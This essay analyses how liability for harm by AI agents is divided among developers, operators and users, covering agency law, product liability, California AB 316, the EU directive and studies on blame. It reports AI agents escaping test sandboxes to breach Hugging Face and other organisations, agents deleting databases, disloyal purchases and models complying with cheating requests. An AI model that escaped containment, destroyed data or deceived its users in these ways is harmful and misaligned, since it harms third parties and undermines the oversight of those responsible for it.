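It is best if both the developer and the operator take care. If only one of them could, it should be the operator, even though the developer's precaution costs a fifth as much. Economists often recommend putting the loss on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can prevent it most cheaply. In this example, that advice is misleading if "cheaply" refers only to the price of the precaution. Even on a better reading, it picks one party when both are needed.

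Suppose the operator bears a fraction s of any loss and the developer bears the rest. If the developer has added the confirmation step, the operator's precautions reduce the expected loss from 400 to 80. The operator saves 320 × s and spends 100, so the precautions are worth taking if s is above 100/320, or about 31 percent. If the operator has taken its precautions, the confirmation step reduces the expected loss from 200 to 80. The developer saves 120 × (1 − s) and spends 20, so the step is worth adding if the developer's share is above one sixth, which means s is below about 83 percent. Both therefore take care if s is between about 31 and 83 percent.

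The precautions are the same anywhere in this wide range, which includes both of the operator's Shapley shares, 1/3 and 2/3. Choosing between those shares would change who pays but not how many databases are lost. A third loose permission would reduce the operator's share to 25 percent, which is below the range, and the operator would stop taking precautions. If the operator's share is too low, the total rises from 200 to 420, but if it is too high, the total rises only to 300. With these numbers, someone unsure of the range's limits should lean towards giving the operator a larger share.

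If the rest of the loss is assigned to the agent instead of the developer, and nobody pays it, the developer has no financial reason to add the confirmation step. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes a general point from Shavell's work, that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party the rule doesn't hold liable will tend to invest too little in preventing it.

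Sometimes no fixed split of the loss gives both parties enough reason to take care. If the operator's precautions cost 300 instead of 100, it is still best for both to take care, at a total of 400 against 420 for the developer alone. But the operator would now need to bear about 94 percent of the loss to have reason to take precautions, and the developer still needs to bear about 17 percent, which together exceed 100 percent. Making payment depend on conduct solves this. The operator bears the whole loss if it skips its precautions, and the developer bears it otherwise. The operator then takes precautions, because they cost 300 and skipping them would bring an expected loss of 400. The developer adds the confirmation step, because the step and the remaining loss total 100, against 200 without the step.

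*Liability for Robots* (2021) suggests a similar combination, in which operators and victims are liable for their negligence and manufacturers are liable for accidents that involve no negligence. This arrangement works only if someone can check whether the operator took its precautions.

Even when the developer and the operator are both careful, an expected loss of 80 remains. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) distinguishes how carefully people do something from whether they do it at all. An operator that bears none of the 80 will hand work to agents even when the benefit is smaller than the expected loss. If the operator bears all of it, the developer has less reason to look for a safer design. In *Sharing Residual Liability*, Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016) examine whether the parties should divide this remaining loss.

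### Where the assumptions fail

The example assumes that both parties know every number in the table, but even insurers struggle to estimate how often an agent will destroy something, and few operators know how useful their backups are until they need them. The 83 percent limit depends on how much a confirmation step helps when the operator is already careful, which hardly anyone has measured.

Shavell's 1980 comparison also assumes that people are indifferent to risk and that the legal system costs nothing to run. Neither holds for a small firm. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million averages out to a loss of 1,000, but losing the million would bankrupt the firm. A firm that can pay only 50,000 will also treat any larger loss to other people as a loss of 50,000, and take too little care. Calabresi's total includes the cost of running the rules, and that can reverse the answer. If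 working out the split costs more than 100 a year for each operator, leaving the whole loss with the operator, at a total of 300, would be cheaper. That is roughly what happens now when an agent deletes its operator's own files and nobody sues.

Most users never sue, which matters most for the developer. *Principles for Product Liability with Application to AI*, a post on LessWrong, points out that a company makes a design change once, while users would otherwise have to be careful all the time. A change that costs 20,000 and protects 1,000 operators costs 20 per operator. But if nine in ten operators never claim, a developer with a nominal share of 50 percent bears 5 percent, well below the 17 percent at which the confirmation step becomes worthwhile.

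Developers can also respond to liability by raising prices. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes a theoretical market in which making the supplier of an AI model liable for accidents leaves everyone's safety investment and profits unchanged, and the supplier charges its business customers more. This result comes from one model of the market, but it suggests that the party a rule holds liable may not be the one that ends up paying.

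A larger share of responsibility does not always make people more careful. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models doctors who are liable for relying on a tool that works less well for disadvantaged patients. As liability rises, doctors can go from overusing the tool to underusing it and back to overusing it, because the tool's maker changes its design in response.

The example also leaves out who chooses the share. Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, models an online clinic where doctors can quickly confirm an AI system's diagnosis or make their own. An independent diagnosis cuts the error rate from 10 to 5 percent. With a loss of 2,000 per error, that saves 100 on average, but it takes extra effort from the doctor, which Xiao values at 60. Doctors therefore make the effort only if they bear more than 60 percent of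 the loss. The clinic sets the share, and its own costs are lowest at 40 percent, where the doctors just confirm the AI system's diagnosis. Quick confirmation requires fewer doctors, and shifting more liability onto them adds other costs. The figures are illustrative, but a company that writes its own terms has the same reason to choose the share that suits it. In Xiao's model, the gap between the clinic's choice and the best one for society widens as errors become more serious.

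## How the law divides responsibility for harm when nothing was agreed

An online clinic can set its doctors' share of liability in their contracts. But a stranger harmed by an AI agent usually has no contract with anyone involved, so courts apply general rules, most of them much older than computers. Some of these rules make one person liable for what another did, while others make people liable for their own carelessness or for the products they sell. If several parties are liable, further rules divide the damages among them.

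### Answering for someone else's acts

*Agency law* covers relationships in which one person, the *principal*, has another, the *agent*, act on their behalf and under their control. In this legal sense, an agent is a human being or a company.

A legal agent has *actual authority* to do what the principal asked and whatever else the agent can reasonably take the request to include. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant who is told at three in the afternoon to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant chooses FedEx at $150 over UPS at $100 and the postal service at $75. The expense is probably authorised, because the job was urgent and the boss said nothing about price. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) has a similar example in which the boss sets a limit of $100. An assistant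 who then spends $150 has exceeded that authority and owes the boss $50. If the assistant is a program, it cannot pay the $50 itself, so someone else must.

Someone has *apparent authority* when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that the person can act for the principal. If a firm lets a dismissed buyer keep his title and company email address, suppliers may be able to hold the firm to his orders. The doctrine matters most for contracts, but it can also make a principal liable for false statements by someone who seemed to speak for them.

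For injuries and damage, courts decide who is liable mainly by looking at control. Employers are liable for harm their employees negligently cause at work, but someone who hires an *independent contractor* is usually not liable for the contractor's negligence. Under the *control test*, a worker is an employee if the person hiring them controls how the work is done, and a contractor if that person specifies only the result. A restaurant is therefore liable when its delivery driver negligently hits a cyclist, while a family that hires a removal firm is normally not liable if the firm's driver does the same.

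An employer's liability also has limits. If the delivery driver turns off the route to buy a coffee and hits someone, courts may call this a *detour*, a minor departure from the job, and the restaurant is still liable. If the driver takes the van to the seaside for the weekend and hits someone there, that is a *frolic*, and only the driver is liable.

### Fault, defects and the division of the bill

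Operators and developers can also be liable for what they did themselves. An operator may be negligent for giving an agent access it did not need, and a developer for releasing the agent without proper testing. In either case the claimant has to show that the harm was foreseeable. As with the bus company that skips brake inspections, it may be enough that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care, but points out that it does not determine how to divide the fault between several parties.

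Under strict product liability, a claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The defect may be a flaw in one item, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning. For designs, American courts often ask whether a safer alternative was practical, which comes close to asking whether the manufacturer took reasonable care. With an AI agent, the obvious alternative is a confirmation step before irreversible actions. *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises the work of the legal scholar Maarten Herbosch, who would treat substandard training data as a manufacturing defect, so that claimants would not have to argue about alternative designs. American courts have not settled whether software is a product, though in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims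 over Character Technologies' chatbot go ahead.

When more than one party is at fault, most American states apply *comparative fault*, which assigns each party a percentage of the fault and reduces the victim's compensation by the victim's share. Suppose an AI agent that runs a warehouse switches off the cooling and ruins $100,000 of a supplier's stock. A jury assigns 50 percent of the fault to the operator, 40 percent to the developer and 10 percent to the supplier, who ignored an alarm, so the supplier can recover at most $90,000.

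A separate rule determines who pays the $90,000. Under *several liability*, each defendant owes only its own share. Under *joint and several liability*, the supplier can collect the full amount from either defendant, who can then claim *contribution*, meaning reimbursement of the other's share.

| | Both defendants can pay | The operator is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | The operator pays $50,000 and the developer $40,000 | The developer pays $40,000 and the supplier loses the other $50,000 |
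| Joint and several liability | Either pays $90,000 and recovers the other's share | The developer pays $90,000 and recovers nothing |

Whether liability is joint or several determines who bears the loss when a defendant can't pay, which matters if the operator is a private user and the developer is one of the richest companies in the world. States differ. Florida mostly uses several liability. California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses, but only severally liable for harms such as pain and suffering. Under several liability, victims would also go uncompensated for any share of responsibility that jurors assigned to the AI system itself, as some mock jurors did in Nguyen and colleagues' study.

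In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67 percent of the fault for a fatal crash on the driver, George McGee, and 33 percent on Tesla, whose Autopilot driver-assistance system was switched on at the time. In April 2019 McGee's Tesla had run through a T-junction in Key Largo and hit a parked car while he was reaching for a phone he had dropped. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. The jury set compensation at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The company said it would appeal.

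McGee's position resembled that of an operator, since he chose to use the system and had to supervise it. Tesla had decided which roads Autopilot would work on and how it would check that the driver was paying attention. The jury put most of the fault on the person nearest to the machine, as Elish would have predicted, but it also held the maker liable, whereas the maker escaped criminal liability after the Uber crash. Punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, raised Tesla's bill to more than five times its share of the compensation, so the percentages of fault are a poor guide to the total owed. One jury's verdict on a driver-assistance system does not bind a court judging a software agent, but it shows that a maker can owe a large sum even when most of the fault is the user's.

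### Yao's comparison with contractors and employees

Yao uses the interaction log to sort harmful steps into kinds, then matches each kind with a doctrine that courts already apply to people.

| What happened | Human counterpart | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chose an unauthorised means to the user's goal | An independent contractor | Mainly the developer or the company that deployed the agent, and the user too if they knowingly approved the means |
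| The agent pursued a substituted goal | An employee on a frolic | The developer, under strict product liability |
| A person acted on the system's advice | A professional who relies on a consultant | Depends on whether the system showed how uncertain it was |
| A person directed every step | Someone using an ordinary tool | The usual rules on defects and warnings apply |

When a professional uses an AI system, the system proposes and the person acts, which is the reverse of delegation. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal court in New York in 2023 sanctioned lawyers who filed a brief citing court decisions ChatGPT had invented and kept defending them after others had questioned whether they existed. Yao compares a lawyer in that position to a doctor who relies on a radiologist's reading but still has to question anything plainly wrong. The developer should share the liability if its product presented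 the invented cases as if it had looked them up. If the product labelled them as unverified and included a warning to check them, the lawyers are mainly to blame.

The other comparisons assume a human worker who can be held responsible. When an employee goes on a frolic, the employer escapes liability because the employee can be held liable instead. A human contractor likewise has money and insurance, and a reputation to lose. An AI agent has none of these, so Yao treats the developer as the responsible party, comparing it to someone who supplied a contractor with dangerous tools and no restrictions on their use. The comparison suits the Davos case, where the agent could sign contracts without a spending cap, but it suits PocketOS less well, because the dangerous tool there was an access token that Crane's own company had created and left in a file.

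The frolic doctrine cannot make the developer liable either, because it only releases the employer. The developer's liability has to come from product law, which requires a defect. For Yao, the defect is the lack of a mandatory check that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal. This check is part of a proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard, which would require developers to build in four things: confirmation before high-risk steps, honest signals of uncertainty, regular checks against the user's goal during long tasks, and logs that nobody can alter undetected. A court could check whether a product has these features without understanding the neural network. But a developer could build all four badly, and it is harder to establish whether they work well enough to prevent harm.

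### Does it pay to set fewer conditions?

Suppose two firms use the same agent to collect unpaid bills. A cautious firm tells it to send polite emails, contact only the customer, and show a manager any message that mentions a court. A casual firm types "get these bills paid". In each case the agent writes to a customer's bank and falsely accuses the customer of fraud.

The cautious firm specified how to do the work, so under the control test it looks like an employer and is liable for the accusation. The casual firm specified only the result, so it looks like a client who hired a contractor, and under Yao's scheme most of the liability passes to the developer. The firm that took more care is worse off, and a lawyer might advise it to delete its instructions. That would be perverse, because the instructions make such accusations less likely.

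The word "knowingly" weakens the reply. It covers a user who reads a warning and switches on an autonomous mode anyway, but less clearly covers the casual firm, which never opened the settings or thought about the risk. If only informed choices count against an operator, the operator can benefit from remaining uninformed.

American courts usually base the control test on the principal's *right* to control the work, whether or not the principal uses it. The casual firm could have given the agent detailed instructions or stopped it, so it had much the same power as the cautious firm. Both firms may therefore be employers. But neither could control how the model worked inside, and an agent can finish the damage before anyone sees a reason to stop it.

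Negligence is the more useful corrective. Even a client who hires a contractor is liable for their own carelessness, for instance in choosing someone obviously unfit for the job. The casual firm set no limits on what its agent could say to customers, or to which customers. A court can treat that as a failure to take reasonable care, however it classifies the agent. It would be sensible to count missing conditions as carelessness, and to use the control test only to decide whether an operator who was not careless is still liable for an agent's mistakes. The cautious firm might still be liable for the accusation, but it would be no worse off than the casual one.

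### Where AI agents differ from human ones

All these comparisons assume that AI agents are similar enough to human agents for the same rules to work. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, thinks that they raise similar problems but that the remedies are much less similar. Kolt gives the example of an incomplete instruction in which a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. A human agent would have to interpret this reasonably and sometimes ask the user questions, and Kolt expects AI agents to need similar rules. A human agent must also tell the principal any important facts that the agent knows or should know, but researchers can't yet reliably establish what an AI system "knows".

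Principals usually control human agents through incentives, monitoring and the threat of enforcement. Kolt doubts these will work on AI systems that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions nobody can interpret. Desai and Riedl reject treating software as a human agent altogether. Legal agency requires both sides to consent, which software cannot do. The prospect of losing pay, owing damages or going to prison can deter human agents from exceeding their authority, but it does not deter software.

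Kolt wants new technical and legal infrastructure, whereas Desai and Riedl want to use agency law as a list of harms to prevent, mostly through engineering. They point out that an agent cannot buy anything unless the seller's system accepts the order, and that online shops, card companies and marketplaces already have ways of handling bad orders and dishonest traders. This is a good argument about shopping, where the seller has its own reasons to check who is buying and whether they can pay, but it is much weaker elsewhere. At PocketOS, the hosting company's interface accepted the command that deleted the database, and MJ Rathbun could publish on its blog without going through a seller.

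The comparison also leaves out the developer. Agency law assumes that an agent serves only the principal, but Kolt observes that AI agents, most of which come from profit-making companies, are not loyal in this way by default. Riedl and Desai describe a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the company behind the agent, which does not appear in the transaction, has a deal with the seller. The user pays an extra $25, probably without knowing it. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty.

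*AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (Lee, 2025) argues that agency law has no category for the companies that develop AI agents. Lee calls these developers *shadow principals* because they keep a strong but incomplete and mostly hidden influence over an agent that supposedly acts for its user. In Lee's view, this gap leaves courts with no clear basis for imposing duties on developers that would protect users and third parties. Lee would keep agency law and adapt duties such as loyalty to cover developers.

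Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests a simpler way to bring in the developer, which is to treat the company that provides the AI agent as the customer's legal agent and the software as the company's tool. A company can consent, owe loyalty and pay damages, so most of Desai and Riedl's objections no longer apply. A provider that exceeded its authority would be liable to the customer unless the customer approved the act afterwards (ratification). The suggestion works best for an agent that a company runs as a service. It offers little to someone who runs free software such as OpenClaw on their own computer, because nobody is providing a service.

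### Blaming the machine in court

Air Canada's attempt to blame its chatbot is the best-known example of a company arguing that an AI system should be held responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could claim the bereavement discount after buying a full-price ticket, but he had to apply before the flight. According to *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the airline also argued that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy.

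The tribunal ruled that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and that it made "no difference whether the information comes from a static page or a chatbot". The tribunal treated the chatbot's answer as something the airline had told a customer, so it did not have to decide whether the chatbot was an employee, a contractor or a tool. If the chatbot's supplier was at fault, it was up to Air Canada to pursue that company.

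The ruling comes from a small claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. It also concerned information on the company's own website, which is easy to attribute to the company. When an agent damages someone else's system, it does more than pass on its operator's words, and a court might still want to know who was careless.

California has put a similar principle into a statute. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, applies to any defendant, whether a company or a private user, who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Such a defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (text reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 316*, 2025).

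The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this argument, but the bill's supporters did not want to wait decades for courts to reject the argument. A later analysis for the California Legislature connected it with *intervening causation*, the rule that an independent force can break the causal chain between someone's carelessness and the harm. A developer might have argued that its agent's decision was such a force.

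The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read the bill as banning all evidence about an AI system, including evidence that someone else was at fault. The enacted law addresses this objection by letting defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people or companies. An operator and a developer can therefore blame each other, but neither can assign part of the blame to the AI system.

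The statute rules out only one excuse. The claimant still has to prove everything they had to prove before, as the technology policy group CITED, which supported the bill, acknowledged. A developer who may not say "the agent did it by itself" may still say "nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do", and both statements can rest on the same facts. If a court accepts that the harm was unforeseeable, a negligence claim fails and the victim bears the loss. Matthias's argument about machines that nobody can predict therefore still applies in part, because the statute preserves evidence on foreseeability.

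### Europe's new product rules

The European Union has gone further towards strict liability. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product-liability rules from 1985. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states have until 9 December 2026 to turn it into national law. It applies only to products put on the market after that date, so most claims about older products will still fall under the old rules. Claimants also have to check what their own country has enacted, because a directive works through national legislation.

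EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, which gives the reasons behind the rules, states that software developers, including providers of AI systems, should count as manufacturers. That settles the question for Europe, though American courts are still arguing about it. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that courts should consider all the circumstances, including the product's labelling and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. A company that sells an agent and the developer of the model inside it could therefore both be liable for a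 defect in the model. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* notes that several companies can be jointly and severally liable for the same damage, so the victim need not work out each company's share. The companies can settle the shares among themselves, although the maker of the finished product may have agreed by contract not to recover from a very small software supplier.

Manufacturers are normally not liable for a defect that arose after the product went on sale. They can still be liable for some later defects within their control, such as those caused by their own software updates. This exception matters for a machine like Matthias's adaptive lift, which changed its settings after it left the factory. The maker would have a much weaker excuse if it still controlled the lift's software than if it had handed the system over permanently.

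The directive's greatest limitation is the kinds of loss it covers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. The directive also covers private property and private data, but not data that people use for their work. Its rules were written for products such as appliances that can explode, so they protect people best against physical harm, which software agents seldom cause. The directive probably wouldn't have helped in any of the three incidents examined earlier with Yao's questions, because the Davos sponsorship cost money, the blog post attacked a reputation, and PocketOS lost business records.

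Claims for other losses still depend on each country's rules on fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove when an AI system was involved, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps this left with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for legislation. The Parliament is divided. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that a Green member defended new rules by remarking that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes in someone's house. Product liability already covers exploding chargers. The case for new rules is stronger for a business that loses its database, because it cannot use the product directive and has to prove fault inside a system it cannot examine.

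### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, Stan (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had also escaped during testing and breached other organisations. Stan concludes that nobody is quite sure who is liable when no human told an agent to attack.

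Civil liability is clearer here because OpenAI had built the models and was testing them, which made it both developer and operator, as Amazon was with Kiro. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, calls the agents "improperly sandboxed", meaning that the closed environment meant to contain them was not set up properly. If that is right, the failure lay in the limits and access around the test. Hugging Face set none of those conditions. At most, its defences could have been better, and comparative fault might reduce its compensation for that reason. Dividing responsibility between conditions and execution may help engineers decide whether to repair the sandbox or the model, but it would not change what OpenAI owes, because OpenAI is responsible for both.

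To succeed in a negligence claim, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care to contain its agents and that this caused a loss the law recognises. It would not have to prove that anyone ordered the attack. Showing a recognised loss may be the harder part, because American courts often refuse to compensate strangers in negligence for purely financial losses, and the cost of investigating a breach may count as one. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees important gaps in liability for AI agents, especially the liability of model developers.

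Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, has argued that no new category is needed for AI agents. He said in September that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does so, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?". Zweifel-Keegan reports that Ferguson regards human-sounding language about agents as a way for companies to avoid liability for outcomes they caused. Ferguson also thinks existing laws should be tried before anyone writes new ones.

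Calling an agent a tool is a good answer to a company that blames its own software. It fits unexpected actions less well, because the tool in Ferguson's example does what someone told it to do. It also doesn't divide responsibility between an agent's user and its developer when they are separate. Ferguson did not have to choose between them at OpenAI, because the company was both. His record suggests he would hold the user responsible. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed an FTC settlement with Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews, and argued against penalising a developer because others might misuse a product with many uses. The FTC cancelled the order the following year. On his reasoning, a shop whose agent deceives customers would answer for the deception, and the developer would be liable only for something more, such as a defective design or a broken promise about safety.

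According to press reports at the end of September, the FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which evaluates AI models for safety. The investigation reportedly concerns safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents operated outside their sandboxes. An outside evaluator can be the operator during a test while the developer supplies only the model, which would again leave two parties to divide responsibility between. But the FTC acts for the public, so an order against a company would not by itself settle what the company owed an organisation its agents had broken into.

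Criminal law fits less well. At a Senate hearing on rogue AI that week, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm agreed that agents do not act independently of their creators, but warned that hacking laws are poorly suited to holding anyone liable for what agents do. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer. An employee who deliberately broke into Hugging Face would plainly meet that requirement. A company that meant its agents to stay in a sandbox, and built it badly, was careless but did not intend a break-in. Prosecutors would have a stronger case against someone who told an agent to get into another company's systems and left it to work out how.

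## Why settle the division before the outcome is known

A court that applies these rules already knows that something went wrong, and each party knows which answer would cost it least. Both facts are reasons to divide responsibility before the agent starts work. Arguments from care, evidence and insurance also support doing so, though they vary widely in strength. The parties can settle the division in a contract, or a legislature can do it for them, and some objections apply only to contracts.

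### Judging a decision by how it turned out

*Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes two errors people make when judging someone's conduct after an accident. Hindsight bias makes the accident seem more predictable than it was, and outcome bias makes people assume that whoever caused it was careless.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments on hindsight. Students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some also read which outcome had supposedly occurred, although most of these reports were false. Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57 percent. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, students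 who read that an outcome had occurred rated it as more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average. When Fischhoff told other students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, they still overestimated what they would have known.

Later attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success, with 890 participants in 2021, and two failures. In one of the failures, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), the average effect was 0.12 standard deviations among 431 Brazilians, compared with 0.60 in the successful study. Hindsight may have little effect on people who read about remote events that do not matter to them.

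A mock trial comes closer to the choices an operator makes. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked 76 Stanford students about a city that could spend $100,000 a year on a winter attendant, who would raise its drawbridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would cost $1 million, so the attendant was worth paying for only if the chance of a flood was above 10 percent a year. Of the students who heard the evidence at a planning meeting before any flood, 24 percent would have hired the attendant, while 57 percent of those who heard it at a trial after a flood held the city liable for not hiring one. In about half of the trials, the judge warned the students about hindsight and told them to imagine other ways events could have gone. The warning made almost no difference, as 56 percent of those students held the city liable, compared with 58 percent of the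 others.

The study was small, and each student decided alone, without the discussion a real jury would have. People are also more likely to look for someone to blame at a trial than in a planning meeting. But an operator deciding whether to pay someone to watch an agent is in much the same position as the city, and whoever judges the operator later will be in the position of the students at the trial.

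The evidence for outcome bias is stronger. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 percent of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average if the patient survived and −0.05 if he died. They knew the risk in both versions, so they were not just revising their estimate of it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated this with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome, and found a larger effect, roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations. Even people who said outcomes should not count were affected.

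Baron and Hershey point out that someone who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably treat a bad result as a sign of a bad decision. *Hindsight Evidence* criticises American courts for having no consistent approach to when an outcome counts as evidence in this way. If an operator kept no record of the risks it considered, a court has little evidence besides the outcome. A record made before the task started would show what the operator knew, so the court would have to infer much less from the damage.

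Dividing responsibility in advance does not remove these biases if the terms are vague. If the agreement makes the operator pay for any failure to take "reasonable care", someone still has to judge, after the loss, how much care was reasonable. A judge would need only to read the settings if the agreement instead made the operator pay whenever the operator let the agent delete live data without an approval point. People who write such terms can also make the opposite error, since Kamin and Rachlinski raise the possibility of a "foresight bias", in which people underestimate the chance of something that has not happened yet. Operators and developers should therefore look at how agents have failed elsewhere before deciding which precautions to require.

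### How each side can shift the blame

Delegating a decision changes whom people blame for it, even when no machine is involved. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points worth money. The first player could give everyone 5 points, or choose an unfair split that gave 9 each to the first two players and 1 each to the other two. The first player could also hand the choice to the second player, who could not refuse it. One of the two players who stood to lose from the unfair split could then spend a point to take up to seven points away from other players. In a separate version, the first player could leave the choice to a computerised die, with a 40 percent chance of the unfair split.

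| Who or what chose the unfair split | Average points taken from the first player | Average points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The first player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The second player, after delegation | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The die, after delegation | 2.98 | 0.68 |

First players who delegated to a person avoided more than two thirds of the punishment for an unfair split. They seem to have expected this, since 56 percent of first players delegated when the others could punish, compared with 17 percent when nobody could. Delegating also earned them the most, an average of 5.93 points, compared with less than 5 for making either choice themselves.

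The option to delegate did not appear to make the results less fair. When players could be punished, 61 percent of groups that could delegate reached the fair split, compared with 63 percent of groups that could not. With only 32 to 36 groups in each version, a small difference could have gone unnoticed, but delegation mainly affected who was punished. Shifting punishment to someone else does not always work. In Garofalo and Rott's experiment in *Shifting blame?*, recipients punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more when the spokesperson announced the decision-maker's unfair choice.

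An AI agent resembles both the second player and the die in some ways. People who think the agent made a decision may excuse its operator more readily than people who see it as an unpredictable device. How much the operator specified also matters. In the bank-hacking study, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants rated the person's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI system's at 47 when the person ordered the system to hack. When the person asked only for money, the ratings were 50 and 74. It is reasonable to blame someone less for a crime they did not order, but doing so also rewards an operator for saying as little as possible about how the agent should reach the goal.

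Some people take advantage of that vagueness. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people one cent per point for the die rolls they reported, so anyone could earn more by lying. In the first study, 597 people either reported ten rolls themselves or left the reporting to a program. About 95 percent of those who reported their own rolls were honest. That share fell to about 75 percent when people had to write a rule for what the program should report for each roll, to about 50 percent when they trained it by choosing examples, and to about 15 percent when they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In a second study, people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who delegated were almost the same.

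The dial let people ask for profit without mentioning a lie. When other participants wrote instructions in their own words, as people do with today's agents, only about a quarter said they had asked for any cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people. So a written prompt does not by itself make people dishonest, though one that names only a target resembles the dial. The language models also complied much more often than human assistants did. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98 percent of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79 percent. Those models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The human motive is less likely to have changed, and a rule that held whoever set the goal responsible for the means would weaken it, though Köbis and colleagues did not test such a rule.

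Developers can benefit from a different feature of ordinary judgment. Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) gave 786 people stories in which a car with two drivers, one in charge and one as a backup, killed a pedestrian. Either driver could be a person or a machine. If only one driver made a mistake, participants mainly blamed that driver, human or machine. If a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants rated the person about 17 points higher than the machine on a 100-point scale of blame and causal responsibility. A machine in charge scored 57 when its backup was a person and 68 for the same mistake when its backup was another machine. A human supervisor who does nothing useful can thus still reduce the blame on the manufacturer, as in a moral crumple zone. Awad and colleagues warn that juries may therefore be too lenient on the makers of such cars.

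People blamed the AI system more than the person in the hacking story, where only the system chose to do something wrong, and less in the car stories, where both drivers failed. That difference probably explains the results. So after a loss, the operator's best argument is that the agent chose the harmful step by itself, and the developer's is that a person should have stopped it. Both can be true of the same incident, as they may have been in the Kiro outage. These studies measured public reactions to invented stories, and evidence and legal rules restrain a court. But the parties will still select their evidence to support those arguments.

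If the operator has already agreed to pay for any deletion it could have blocked, it gains nothing by calling the deletion the agent's choice. The parties may still disagree about whether the operator could have blocked it. Dividing responsibility in advance narrows the dispute to that question, which they can often settle by checking the agent's permissions.

### Care, evidence and price

The prospect of being held responsible can make people careful only while they can still take precautions. If responsibility for a deletion is settled only afterward, the decision cannot prompt anyone to test the backups beforehand. In the version of Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment without delegation, the share of first players who chose the fair split rose from 35 to 63 percent when they knew that others could punish them. The experiment tested fairness rather than care, but the order of events matters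 in the same way.

People already know that they can be sued for negligence, so agreeing on a division in advance makes them more careful only if they would otherwise misjudge what they will have to pay. Uncertainty alone need not cause that misjudgment, because an operator that sees an even chance of bearing the whole loss has as much at stake, on average, as one that has agreed to bear half. The problem arises when both parties are too optimistic. Suppose the operator expects to bear only 20 percent of any loss because the agent acts by itself, and the developer expects to bear only 20 percent because the operator chooses the settings. Neither considers the remaining 60 percent when deciding what to spend on safeguards. If they agree to bear half each, their decisions together take the whole loss into account.
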